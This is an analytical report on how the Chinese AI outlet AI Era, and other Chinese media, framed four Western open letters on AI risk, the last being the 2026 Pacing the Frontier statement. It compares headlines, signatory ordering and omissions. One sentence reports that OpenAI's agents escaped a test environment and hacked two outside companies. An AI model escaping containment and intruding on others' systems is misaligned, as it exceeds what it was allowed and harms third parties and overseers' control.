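# How AI Era (新智元) reported Western open letters on AI risk to Chinese readers

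## AI Era, the letters and how to judge a report's framing

AI Era (新智元, Xin Zhiyuan) is a Chinese media outlet that covers artificial intelligence, mainly through an account on the messaging app WeChat. Between March 2023 and July 2026, scientists, executives and public figures, most of them based in the West, signed four widely reported declarations about the dangers of advanced AI. Chinese readers who did not read the English originals depended on outlets like AI Era to learn who the signatories were and what they wanted. Such an outlet can present a declaration as a warning to heed, a claim to doubt, or a move in a contest between companies or countries. This report is about which of these approaches AI Era took.

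Only one AI Era article on the declarations is available in full, and it covers the newest of them, the Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026. AI Era's articles on the two letters of 2023 have not been found. The evidence is therefore enough for a close reading of one article, but not to show whether the outlet grew more or less worried over those three years.

### How AI Era publishes

Yang Jing (杨静) founded AI Era in 2015. Yang was then a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which is affiliated with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, according to *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, the newsletter ChinaTalk's guide to Chinese AI news for English speakers. ChinaTalk ranks AI Era among the earliest and most successful AI-focused media ventures in China.

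AI Era's main channel is a WeChat public account, which ChinaTalk calls an Official Account. Anyone can open one and send articles to subscribers' feeds, much as Substack writers do by email. Ministries, newspapers and companies all run them. Other Chinese sites often repost articles from public accounts, so AI Era's articles can reach people who have never subscribed to it. Those copies are hard to trace through machine translation because the software tends to garble the outlet's name. ChinaTalk also rates WeChat's built-in translation as mediocre, which matters when a judgement about framing depends on whether a headline verb means "warn" or "claim".

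AI Era's feed mixes repackaged stories from Western technology media with accessible explanations of new research and material for enthusiasts, and ChinaTalk finds little original reporting in it. The repackaging makes it harder to infer AI Era's intentions from its wording. If an AI Era article called Pacing the Frontier a plan for a slowdown, the word might be AI Era's own, or it might come from Fortune, where Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the workers as asking for help with "an AI slowdown plan". To judge AI Era fairly, a reader needs the original declaration and, where AI Era names it, the Western report its writers worked from.

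### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the pause letter of March 2023. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The best-known signatories were Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) also listed Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, and the AI company heads Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the figure above 1,800 and gave the letter's date as 22 March. The chief executives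 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and neither did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement. Its single sentence of 22 words calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A text this short, with no request to stop, build or pay for anything, was probably easier for company heads to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that carries the sentence, says its purpose is to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts take the gravest risks seriously. Hinton and Bengio are at the top of the list of signatories, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives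 warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted the absence of Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but none from Meta did.

The Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the superintelligence statement, in October 2025. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) counted more than 800 signatures on 22 October, including those of Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* later put the total at 50,000. No head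 of a leading lab signed, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did. Business Today (2025) called this an unusual move from inside a company that is pursuing superintelligence. Even English-language editors had trouble naming the request. Axios called it a "pause" and the Center for AI Safety a "moratorium", though the text sets conditions and no time limit.

On 28 July 2026, in the open letter Pacing the Frontier, employees of the leading AI firms asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted mechanisms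 for later use and did not ask anyone to change the pace now.

akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273. Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the main signatories thezvi named, although Altman said on a podcast that month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Accounts differ about xAI, Musk's AI company, which thezvi found conspicuously missing. Le360 included its staff among the signatories a day later,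 so someone from xAI may have signed in between.

The four letters express similar worries but make different requests. The March 2023 letter called on labs to pause work already under way for a fixed minimum period. The May 2023 extinction statement addresses only how high the danger should rank among global priorities. The 2025 letter called for a ban with no end date that could be lifted if two conditions were met. The 2026 employees' letter asked for a way to slow or stop AI development, but left open whether it should ever be used. The four are easy to confuse because their signatories overlap. Bengio signed the first three and Gao signed the last two. But Amodei, who signed in May 2023 and 2026, signed neither of the Future of Life Institute's letters. A headline saying that AI leaders are once again demanding a halt would be wrong about at least two of the four.

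### Recognising a frame

In 1993, the American communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some parts of reality and making them prominent in a text, so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Under this definition, what a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes.

The sympathetic frame presents a declaration on AI risk as a warning to heed. In this frame, AI may escape human control, the signatories are in a position to know, and their proposals are a reasonable response. The sceptical frame presents the declaration as a claim to doubt, because the danger is speculative or overblown and discussing it draws attention away from harms that already exist. The competitive frame treats the danger as largely irrelevant and presents the declaration as a move that serves the signatories' commercial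 or national interests, for example by slowing a rival, inviting rules that only rich firms can afford to follow, or protecting an American lead.

Headlines are the quickest place to check a report's framing, as coverage of the extinction statement shows. The organisers' headline, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), has "Top AI Scientists" who "warn", and it puts the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". This is stronger than the signed statement, which compares priorities, not the sizes of the risks. DW's headline kept the verb but replaced the scientists with executives. Meyer's (2023) headline in Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, focused on one signatory. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* attributes the warning to Big Tech and adds that it "might be more of the same hype". Chinese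 verbs offer a similar range. 警告 (warn) treats the danger as real, 呼吁 (appeal) reports the request without judging it, and 声称 (claim) casts doubt on it.

A report's framing also depends on which signatories it names, in what order, and how it describes them. On the Center for AI Safety's own list, Hassabis and Amodei are labelled "AI Scientists", while Altman, who appears between them, is among the "Other Notable Figures". Dawn Song signed in 2023 as a professor at Berkeley and in 2026 as a vice-president at Meta. Either description is accurate, but a Meta vice-president sounds less impartial than a professor. A Chinese editor can also move Chinese signatories up the list, which makes a Western declaration look less foreign.

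Writers have the same sort of choice with numbers. In a count by Andrew Trask that thezvi reproduced, 546 of the 1,095 signatures from three companies came from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind. By LinkedIn's figures, that is 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff. A writer can truthfully report that employees of rival labs agree, which makes the report more sympathetic. A writer can also truthfully open with the fact that half of the signatures come from Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, but that prepares the reader for a story about commercial advantage.

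Sentences in the outlet's own voice are the best evidence of a report's framing, because they can't be attributed to a signatory or critic. The blogger thezvi, for example, opened with a personal judgement, calling Pacing the Frontier "the most important open letter in years". An item about the superintelligence statement on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse (2025) ended with a sceptical forecast of "more publicity than real action".

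Critics object to the letters for different reasons, so they need to be sorted before they are counted. Reuters built its sceptical story about the pause letter around four AI experts who were concerned that the letter had cited their work. Popular Science gave space to people who think that exploited labour, stolen data and the energy use of AI deserve the attention that extinction was getting. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, attacked Pacing the Frontier for "softpedaling" the danger. An article that quotes Soares is critical of the statement but more alarmed than its signatories, so it would be wrong to class it as sceptical just because it quotes a critic.

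The competitive frame explains the signatures by what the signatories stand to gain. Claims about motive are the surest sign of this frame, but also the easiest to misread. Reuters corrected its story on the pause letter to say that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, not the primary one. The difference mattered because readers would use it to guess why the letter existed. Mentioning rivalry is not enough to make the frame competitive. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier themselves wrote that companies and countries are under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took up the same point. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better for itself by refusing to hold back, though all would be better off if all held back. A story can describe this competition and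 still take the danger seriously. A Chinese writer would be using the competitive frame by presenting the 2026 request as Washington's scheme for setting China's pace, but not by remarking that an international effort would need China.

An omission from a Chinese version of a Western text does not by itself show why the editor made the cut. The Chinese business site 36Kr, for example, published an abridged translation of an article by Zilan Qian about AI companions. Writing in ChinaTalk, Qian then listed what had been cut: a comparison of American and Chinese regulation, an analysis that tied Beijing's motives to low birth rates, and a passage on an app as a possible security threat. Qian guessed that some of the cuts were due to political sensitivity and the rest to length. In the four declarations, the qualifying words most need checking. Pacing the Frontier becomes a demand to slow down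 if "may need" is dropped, as the superintelligence statement becomes a call for a permanent ban if it loses its two conditions. The pause letter ends with the prospect of "a long AI summer", so a version that left this out would be gloomier than the original.

Few articles keep to one frame. An article can combine an alarming headline, a neutral list of names and a closing remark on who profits, and it is better to call such a piece mixed than to force it into one category. Relaying a warning also doesn't show that an outlet endorses it. An editor may translate one faithfully because it is news, because a Western story was readily available, or because fear draws readers. Entman distinguished the frame in a text from the writer's beliefs and the audience's conclusions, and anyone studying AI Era has to do the same. The outlet's own view can be inferred only from sentences that its writers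 did not borrow or attribute to someone else. Readers' interpretations are even harder to recover, since WeChat accounts often restrict comments.

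## AI Era's articles compared with the original letters

No AI Era article on the pause letter, the extinction statement or the superintelligence statement has turned up, either in Chinese or on sites that repost its work. The only article left to compare is the one on Pacing the Frontier, published on 29 July 2026, a day after the statement, while people in the industry were still arguing about the intrusion at Hugging Face. The business site 36Kr carries an English version, which differs from AI Era's Chinese wording on what the signatories wanted, the most important point.

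### From "pace" to "brake" to "halt"

Pacing the Frontier is short, with two paragraphs of argument before its request to the US government. The signatories begin with the hope that AI could make the future "dramatically better". They then warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They write that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the tools for setting a common pace don't exist.

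To pace something is to set its speed, which can mean slowing it, holding it steady or letting it run. The signatories plainly had slowing in mind, since they wrote about buying time, but only as an option for later. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, treated the need for coordination as uncertain, writing in a comment beside the statement that it helps establish common knowledge about "the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

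AI Era's Chinese headline describes the signatories as 逼AI刹车, "forcing AI to brake". 刹车 can mean a car's brake or the act of braking. AI Era uses it as a verb, so the signatories seem to want AI to slow down now. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, used it as a noun the same morning. Its headline, *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制* (吕, 2026), describes AI workers asking the US government to support cooperation on a "brake" mechanism. This is close to what the signatories wrote, since they asked for a way to slow AI down rather than an immediate slowdown.

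The verb 逼 ("force") departs further from the original than the brake metaphor does. The signatories wrote "We request", and they addressed a government. They have no power to force anybody, and many of them work for the companies whose research would have to slow down. The phrase also leaves out Washington, the tools and the limitation to automated AI research, so that AI as a whole appears to be what must brake. Some of this is ordinary headline compression, but a milder verb would have taken up hardly any more space. The headline of 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, also has AI braking, but its verb is 要求, "ask" or "demand". Chinese headline writers evidently shared the brake metaphor that morning, and AI Era's editors chose to make it more forceful.

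36Kr's English version translates the brake as a "halt", which is stronger, because a driver can brake without stopping. A reader who took the English for AI Era's own wording would conclude that the outlet had told Chinese readers that lab employees wanted AI development to stop. The word also makes the 2026 statement sound like the pause letter of March 2023, whose signatories did ask labs to stop some of their work. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to some of the 2026 signatories and told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". Because "halt" is the translator's word, it should not count as evidence of how AI Era framed the statement.

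English-language outlets, which didn't have to translate the petition, did not always report its request accurately either. *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, described the petition as a call for help in slowing "the release of the most advanced AI models". The signatories' request is about how fast companies develop AI through automated research, not when they release their models.

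The body of AI Era's article accurately reports the request, which was for the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the pace, not for an immediate stop. The exaggeration is confined to the headline, but it is still serious because WeChat subscribers first see an article as a headline in a feed, and those who scrolled past would have seen only the language of forcing and braking. If AI Era's writers had misunderstood the statement, or had wanted to mislead readers about it, the body would probably have repeated the error. More likely, an editor wanted a dramatic headline for a story that the writers had understood.

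### The names and the numbers

AI Era named Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI first, then Dario Amodei and other founders of Anthropic, then Shengjia Zhao and Dawn Song of Meta, followed by Schulman and by Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. The statement's own website, when it had 1,171 signatures, listed Schulman first, then Pachocki, then Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, so AI Era evidently did not just copy the top of that list. Its order goes company by company, starting with the two best-known labs, and most of the people it names are founders or chief scientists. This is a sensible way to show general readers that the signatories know the subject, and it supports a sympathetic reading of the statement.

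The position of the two Meta scientists is harder to explain by their employer's fame, because Dragan comes after both of them even though Google DeepMind's safety work is well known. Their senior posts at Meta may partly explain the order. AI Era also pointed out both scientists' ties to Tsinghua University, one of China's most prestigious. Their posts would have been enough to show their authority, but Chinese readers also learn from the references to Tsinghua that people from their own academic world are among those asking for a way to slow AI down.

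*模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (张, 2026), an article about the same statement from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, left out this detail. It quoted both Zhao and Song but introduced them only by their current posts, including Song's professorship at Berkeley. AI Era's mention of the Tsinghua connection made the statement seem less foreign, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because a Chinese editor might well mention such a connection in a story about a new product too.

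AI Era also told its readers that 46.2% of the signatories came from Anthropic. Andrew Trask counted 546 signatures from Anthropic, and 张 reported a total of 1,178 on the afternoon of 29 July, which would make Anthropic's share just over 46%. The two counts may come from slightly different moments, but AI Era's figure is clearly about right. It is lower than Anthropic's half share in Trask's comparison of three companies because it covers the whole list.

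AI Era was less precise about the share of people who signed under their own names, which it put as high as 80%. In akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list, the share was about 76%. The difference is small, and the share may have shifted as more people signed. Still, the rounding favours the signatories, since signing openly is riskier than signing anonymously.

By contrast, AI Era printed the Anthropic figure, which an editor who wanted to protect the signatories from suspicion could have left out. The figure would have strongly supported a portrayal of the statement as one company's campaign, but AI Era drew no commercial conclusion from it. Readers could use it to question the breadth of the support, though the article did not encourage them to do so.

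### Humanity's good and the companies' interests

AI Era describes employees of competing companies as uniting for the good of humanity. This is the clearest sign of a sympathetic frame in the article, because it goes beyond the statement, in which the signatories described a danger and asked for tools but did not praise their own motives. The text of the statement doesn't establish why they signed, so this flattering claim needs evidence as much as a hostile claim that they signed to protect their market share.

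Western reporters were also struck by the unity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such strong consensus among bitter rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to". AI Era cannot have borrowed the theme from that story, which Fortune published at 4:52 p.m. Eastern time on 29 July, already the next morning in Beijing. AI Era's writers may have found the idea in an earlier post or article, or come to it themselves, since it was obvious from a list on which OpenAI and Anthropic staff appear together.

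In its article, AI Era mentions rivalry between companies only as an obstacle to safety, as the signatories do in their argument. It does not present the statement as a move in that rivalry.

The article also reports Brandon Houghton's worry about concentrated power. This complicates the picture of a united industry acting for everyone's benefit, because people who agree on most other things can still disagree about who should control AI. Someone with this worry takes AI's power seriously and may also fear losing control of the technology, so it is not a sceptical point in the sense used here. AI Era's writers did not ask whether the signatories' employers would end up with the power, which could have turned the worry into a competitive argument.

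AI Era's articles also left out other doubts about the signatories' interests, some of which Chinese readers could find elsewhere the same morning. 虎嗅网's *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告。* (2026) remarked that regulation raises the cost of entry and so helps large companies keep their position. The other article on 虎嗅网 reported an objection from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote that preaching AI doom and centralised regulation was more dangerous. AI Era gave prominence to two Meta scientists who had signed but did not mention that the head of their company disagreed. Zuckerberg's post was only hours old, so AI Era may have finished its article before anyone there had seen it. The point about large companies did not depend on recent news, so its omission is better evidence of the angle AI Era took.

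AI Era's coverage of Sam Altman has a similar gap. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive at length but, unlike The Standard, does not mention that Altman had not signed, so a reader could easily think Altman was a signatory. The quotations don't misrepresent Altman's position, since Altman's public remarks do support the idea of pacing AI. But the omission obscures the difference between agreeing with the idea in an interview and signing a request to the government.

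On the Wednesday in Washington, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. The involvement of a company that the tools would affect weakens the picture of employees uniting on their own initiative, though it doesn't show that they were insincere. AI Era had already published by then, so it would be unfair to count this among its omissions.

A more revealing change is that AI Era's paraphrase names only companies, where the signatories wrote of pressure on "each company—and country". This leaves out part of the argument. If only companies were under pressure, the US government could largely solve the problem by setting one rule for all the American labs. The signatories asked for an international effort because governments also fear falling behind. Nolan described the usual American version of this fear, that a pause would give China an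 advantage.

Political caution may explain the cut, but there is little evidence for it. 张 translated the same sentence with both companies and countries in it, so the phrase was evidently printable in China that day. AI Era may simply have shortened the sentence, or its writers may have thought that a story about Silicon Valley employees needed only Silicon Valley companies. The cut shifts the article away from competition between countries. AI Era did not present the request as an American plan to control China's progress, but it also left out the words that might have led a Chinese reader to ask whether China, too, would have to slow down.

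## How other Chinese outlets reported the same letters

Comparing AI Era with other Chinese outlets helps separate its editors' own choices from habits they shared with competitors. A description that several outlets used reveals little about AI Era, so wording that only AI Era used is better evidence. This comparison works only for July 2026. For the letters of 2023 and 2025, the other coverage shows what Chinese readers could have seen, but not what AI Era wrote. The outlets are only examples, too few to show how common any view was in Chinese media.

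### The pause letter as performance art

On 29 March 2023, as news of the pause letter spread widely on Chinese social media, the WeChat account Founder Park published a long article about it. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reposted the article in September 2026. The repost, 极客公园's *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2026), still carries the original date. Its full headline calls the letter a good question but "more like" performance art (行为艺术). The summary above the repost is harsher, calling the affair a farce (闹剧).

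Founder Park agreed that AI safety deserves attention. Much of its case was about the signatures, which its writers investigated themselves. A screenshot on Twitter appeared to show Sam Altman among the signatories, but they could no longer find his name on the list, and they noticed a typing error in the screenshot. They submitted an invented name with an email address, and the site accepted it, though they couldn't tell whether a person would check it later. They also saw the total fall from 1,125 to 1,123 before they published, and they wrote that many of the people listed did not know they had signed.

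This reporting was useful because it gave readers a reason to distrust the early count of signatures. It has less bearing on whether the letter was right, since a false signature from Altman doesn't weaken the argument in a letter that Yoshua Bengio did sign.

The writers' second objection was that a six-month halt, with governments stepping in if necessary, was naive and unrealistic. They pointed out that OpenAI was taking applications for access to GPT-4 and that developers were eager to build it into their products. They also repeated a question from internet users: would you have wanted to stop mass production of the Ford Model A? The comparison works only if AI is an ordinary product, which the signatories disputed. The writers also cited Altman's view, from an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, that AI's problems are best handled by releasing systems early and learning from them,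 so that nobody has only one chance to get it right. This is a more serious answer to the letter than the car comparison because it offers another way to pursue safety.

Founder Park wrote that a pause would hit OpenAI first, which would not be bad news for some of the signatories. It gave the example of Elon Musk, who was planning a lab to build an alternative to ChatGPT while attacking OpenAI in public. The suspicion behind this competitive frame was reasonable in Musk's case, since he later founded xAI, but it doesn't explain why Bengio signed, or Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Founder Park also looked at the interests of the letter's critics. It reported that Yann LeCun had refused to sign and rejected the letter's premise, and noted that he was the public face of Meta's AI research and so a participant in the race the letter described.

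Founder Park's summary of the letter said that the pause would cover GPT-5, which it described as already in training. The English text printed around the same time by 安全内参, a Chinese cybersecurity site, does not mention GPT-5. Founder Park may have worked from an earlier version or added the example itself. Either way, its readers saw a letter aimed more directly at OpenAI, which strengthens the case about motives.

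安全内参 took its report from another security outlet, 安全牛. The report is much plainer. It names Musk first, then Bengio, Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and it describes the request correctly. It lists the signatories' fears, from fake news to losing control of civilisation, without disputing any of them. It is mildly sympathetic, since the writer notes that Altman, too, had admitted to being a little scared of AI's effects on jobs, elections and disinformation, and concludes that AI development has perhaps (或许) really become a race out of control. Most helpfully, it ends with the complete English letter, so readers could check the Chinese summary.

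On 30 March 2023, the Chinese business site 创头条 published what it called the full text of Musk's open letter, although Musk was only one of the signatories. The translation has several errors that look like machine translation. It translates "intelligence" in the letter's opening phrase, "human-competitive intelligence", as 情报, which means intelligence in the sense of information, and 竞争情报 is the business term for what a company finds out about its rivals. It translates the training of AI systems as 培训, the word for training staff. The signatories asked whether to build minds that might "obsolete and replace us", but in the Chinese version the machines themselves become obsolete. Nobody would choose these words to promote a view of AI risk, so a reader has to rule out bad translation before treating odd wording in a Chinese report as a sign of its framing.

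The argument about competition between countries appeared in two state-run English-language outlets, China Daily and Global Times, on 30 March. Both reported the letter mainly through the response of Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry* (Liu, 2023) reported Zhou's view that it was too soon for Chinese companies to worry because they were two years behind GPT-4. He thought that failing to develop such models would be the biggest security risk of all. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) added his view that China must catch up because the technology would make nations more competitive. It also quoted Jin Xianmin, a quantum researcher in Shanghai, who opposed halting any technological progress.

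Zhou's argument is about national competition, but it is closer to the sceptical frame than to the competitive one. Zhou argued that a country behind in the race has more to lose by stopping than by going on, and did not accuse the signatories of trying to hold China back. The Global Times article wasn't wholly dismissive, since it quoted two of the letter's most alarming questions and ended with China's science minister asking how to deal with ChatGPT ethically. Founder Park's article and these two therefore reached a similar verdict on the pause for different reasons.

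### Extinction of what?

The extinction statement is short but easy to mistranslate. A Chinese developer's blog post gave its subject as 降低人工智能灭绝的风险, literally "reducing the risk of AI extinction". Chinese can put two nouns side by side without a word for the relation between them, and the most natural reading here is that AI might die out. The English wording avoids this by referring to the risk "of extinction from AI". A translator can remove the ambiguity by writing that AI may cause human extinction, as the same blogger did a few paragraphs later.

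A reader of the whole post would have understood the warning, but someone who saw only the quoted sentence, or a machine translation of it, might have thought the signatories wanted to save AI. The English sentence also does not specify whose extinction is at issue. TechNode, an English-language outlet that covers Chinese technology, added the word "human" and wrote of "global human extinction".

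TechNode also reported that three Chinese experts had signed: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The developer's post, though written for Chinese readers, opened with Altman as the "father of ChatGPT" and then named Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. The three Chinese experts appear only in the list of signatories pasted in below, where Ya-Qin Zhang is seventh.

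The count at the time was three. The Center for AI Safety's current list also includes researchers from the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance, a professor at a Beijing institute, and Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Zeng had also signed the pause letter, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Founder Park's list of 13 prominent signatories does not include Zeng, who may have signed after Founder Park published it.

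The superintelligence statement of October 2025 gave Chinese editors better-known signatories to report on. A Future of Life Institute newsletter listed Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and Tsinghua professor, with Bengio, Hinton and Russell as its four examples of scientists who had signed. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, described Zhang, who also signed, as a former president of Baidu who now directs a Tsinghua research institute. It mentioned Yao's and Zhang's signatures in a sentence about the growing AI rivalry between the United States and China, which makes them look like an exception to it.

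According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, Yao and Zhang had started a series of international meetings on AI safety with Bengio and Russell in 2023. A Chinese report could accurately have presented the 2025 statement as partly the work of a group that already included two Tsinghua scientists. An editor could also make Zhang sound like a businessman by mentioning his post at Baidu, or like an academic by mentioning the one at Tsinghua.

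Pacing the Frontier offered less of this material, because its signatories worked for AI companies, most of them American. In July 2026, the only links to Tsinghua were in the biographies of Meta's scientists, and AI Era used them.

### Pacing the Frontier on the same day

The closest counterparts to AI Era's article are pieces by two other WeChat accounts, 夕小瑶科技说 and 01Founder. Huxiu reposted both pieces on 29 July. Like AI Era, the two accounts wrote for people who follow AI closely, and both paired a dramatic headline with more careful text.

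The summary at the top of 夕小瑶科技说's article on 虎嗅网 states that the petitioners want to regulate the pace of AI and are not asking for a direct pause, but the headline says they demand that AI brake. The writer's own image of fitting AI with brakes is closer to the request, as is Yicai's. 01Founder's article on 虎嗅网 explains that the signatories want an international mechanism for controlling the pace "when necessary", but a subheading just below says they hope to press the pause button, which is stronger than anything in AI Era's Chinese headline. 智通财经's *逾1100名AI从业者联名请愿 呼吁美国支持放缓前沿AI研发步伐* (2026) states in its headline that the petitioners want Washington to support slowing AI research, and includes the words "when necessary" only in the text. Other outlets therefore exaggerated in similar ways to AI Era, though none of these headlines uses its verb, "force".

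张, writing in The Paper, was the most explicit, telling readers that the letter does not clearly ask governments or companies to slow or pause development and that it aims to keep the option available while AI continues to advance. The Paper's original headline was equally careful, describing the signatories as calling for regulation of the pace of automated AI development. ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, reposted the article under a headline that said only that they had signed an open letter. A reposted AI Era headline would therefore be weak evidence of what AI Era's own editors chose, since an editor at the reposting site can remove the request from the headline without changing the text.

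Even 张 did not always keep "pace" and "slow" apart. What seems to be The Paper's version of Altman's podcast remark about pacing AI uses the verb 放慢, which can only mean slowing down.

Yicai translated the statement's title, Pacing the Frontier, as 《掌控前沿技术》, roughly "Taking Control of Frontier Technology". Out of context, this could be the name of a national plan to lead in AI. The rest of Yicai's single paragraph is accurate and refers to controlling the pace of automated AI development. The technology site IT168 repeated the title and much of the paragraph that afternoon. It then said the signatories had proposed a cross-border warning system, shared safety tests and joint action once AI reached dangerous thresholds, but the statement contains no such plan. IT168's readers would have thought the signatories agreed on the details far more than they did.

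| Outlet | What the headline conveys | Request in the text | Names at the head of the list | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Era | Signatories force AI to brake | Tools for controlling the pace | Pachocki, Chen, Amodei | Concentrated power |
| 夕小瑶科技说 on 虎嗅网 | Employees demand that AI brake | Control of the pace, not a direct pause | Amodei and Anthropic co-founders | Zuckerberg's objection; leaders changing the rules |
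| 01Founder on 虎嗅网 | Researchers warn all humanity | A mechanism for use when necessary | Pachocki, Chen, Zaremba | Regulation helps large companies |
| The Paper (张) | A call to regulate the pace | Slowing kept available as an option | Clark, Kaplan, Pachocki | None |
| Yicai (吕) | A request for a "brake" mechanism | Tools for controlling the pace | None | None |

AI Era's choice of which names to put first was typical. 01Founder also began with Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and every outlet that named people focused on founders and senior scientists. Both Huxiu headlines favoured the famous companies even more, attributing all 1,100 signatures to staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied 896 by Andrew Trask's count.

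Other outlets also wrote about rivals coming together. 01Founder called it abnormal that companies which compete for researchers, customers and influence in Washington should want a way for everyone to slow down together. 夕小瑶科技说 remarked on how rarely OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind take the same side. Both treated the agreement as surprising. AI Era's article was more sympathetic because it also praised the employees' motives, saying they had united for the good of humanity.

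The same two accounts gave more room to suspicion. 夕小瑶科技说 reported that some academics and people in the industry saw the petition as an attempt by leading companies, after losing ground, to change the rules through regulation. The writer also contrasted the petition with the pause letter, which the summary describes as led by Musk, started by outsiders and lacking core staff from the top companies. That contrast is broadly fair but too neat, because Founder Park's list from 2023 includes Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind. 01Founder made its point about large companies as its own view, but its writer thought that a warning could be both convenient for them and true. It said the signatories really had seen AI's abilities grow faster than people can check and repair the systems. As evidence, it cited an Anthropic model that had found weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms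 in about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000.

The Paper and Yicai, the two conventional news outlets, reported no doubts about the signatories' interests. Yicai's item may have been too short to include any. 张 had the space, but used it to show that supporters of regulation disagree about the details: Amodei wants an agency modelled on the American aviation regulator, with the power to block dangerous models, while Hassabis prefers voluntary checks that later become compulsory. Like these two outlets, and unlike the two WeChat accounts, AI Era did not mention the advantages of regulation for large companies.

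Like AI Era, 张 quoted Altman without mentioning that he had not signed. AI Era's omission of countries from the sentence about competitive pressure is harder to explain. Yicai, IT168, 夕小瑶科技说 and The Paper all kept both companies and countries. The summary of 01Founder's article, like AI Era's paraphrase, mentions only companies that are unwilling to slow down alone. This suggests that AI Era more likely left out countries because it was focusing on Silicon Valley firms than because it was politically cautious.
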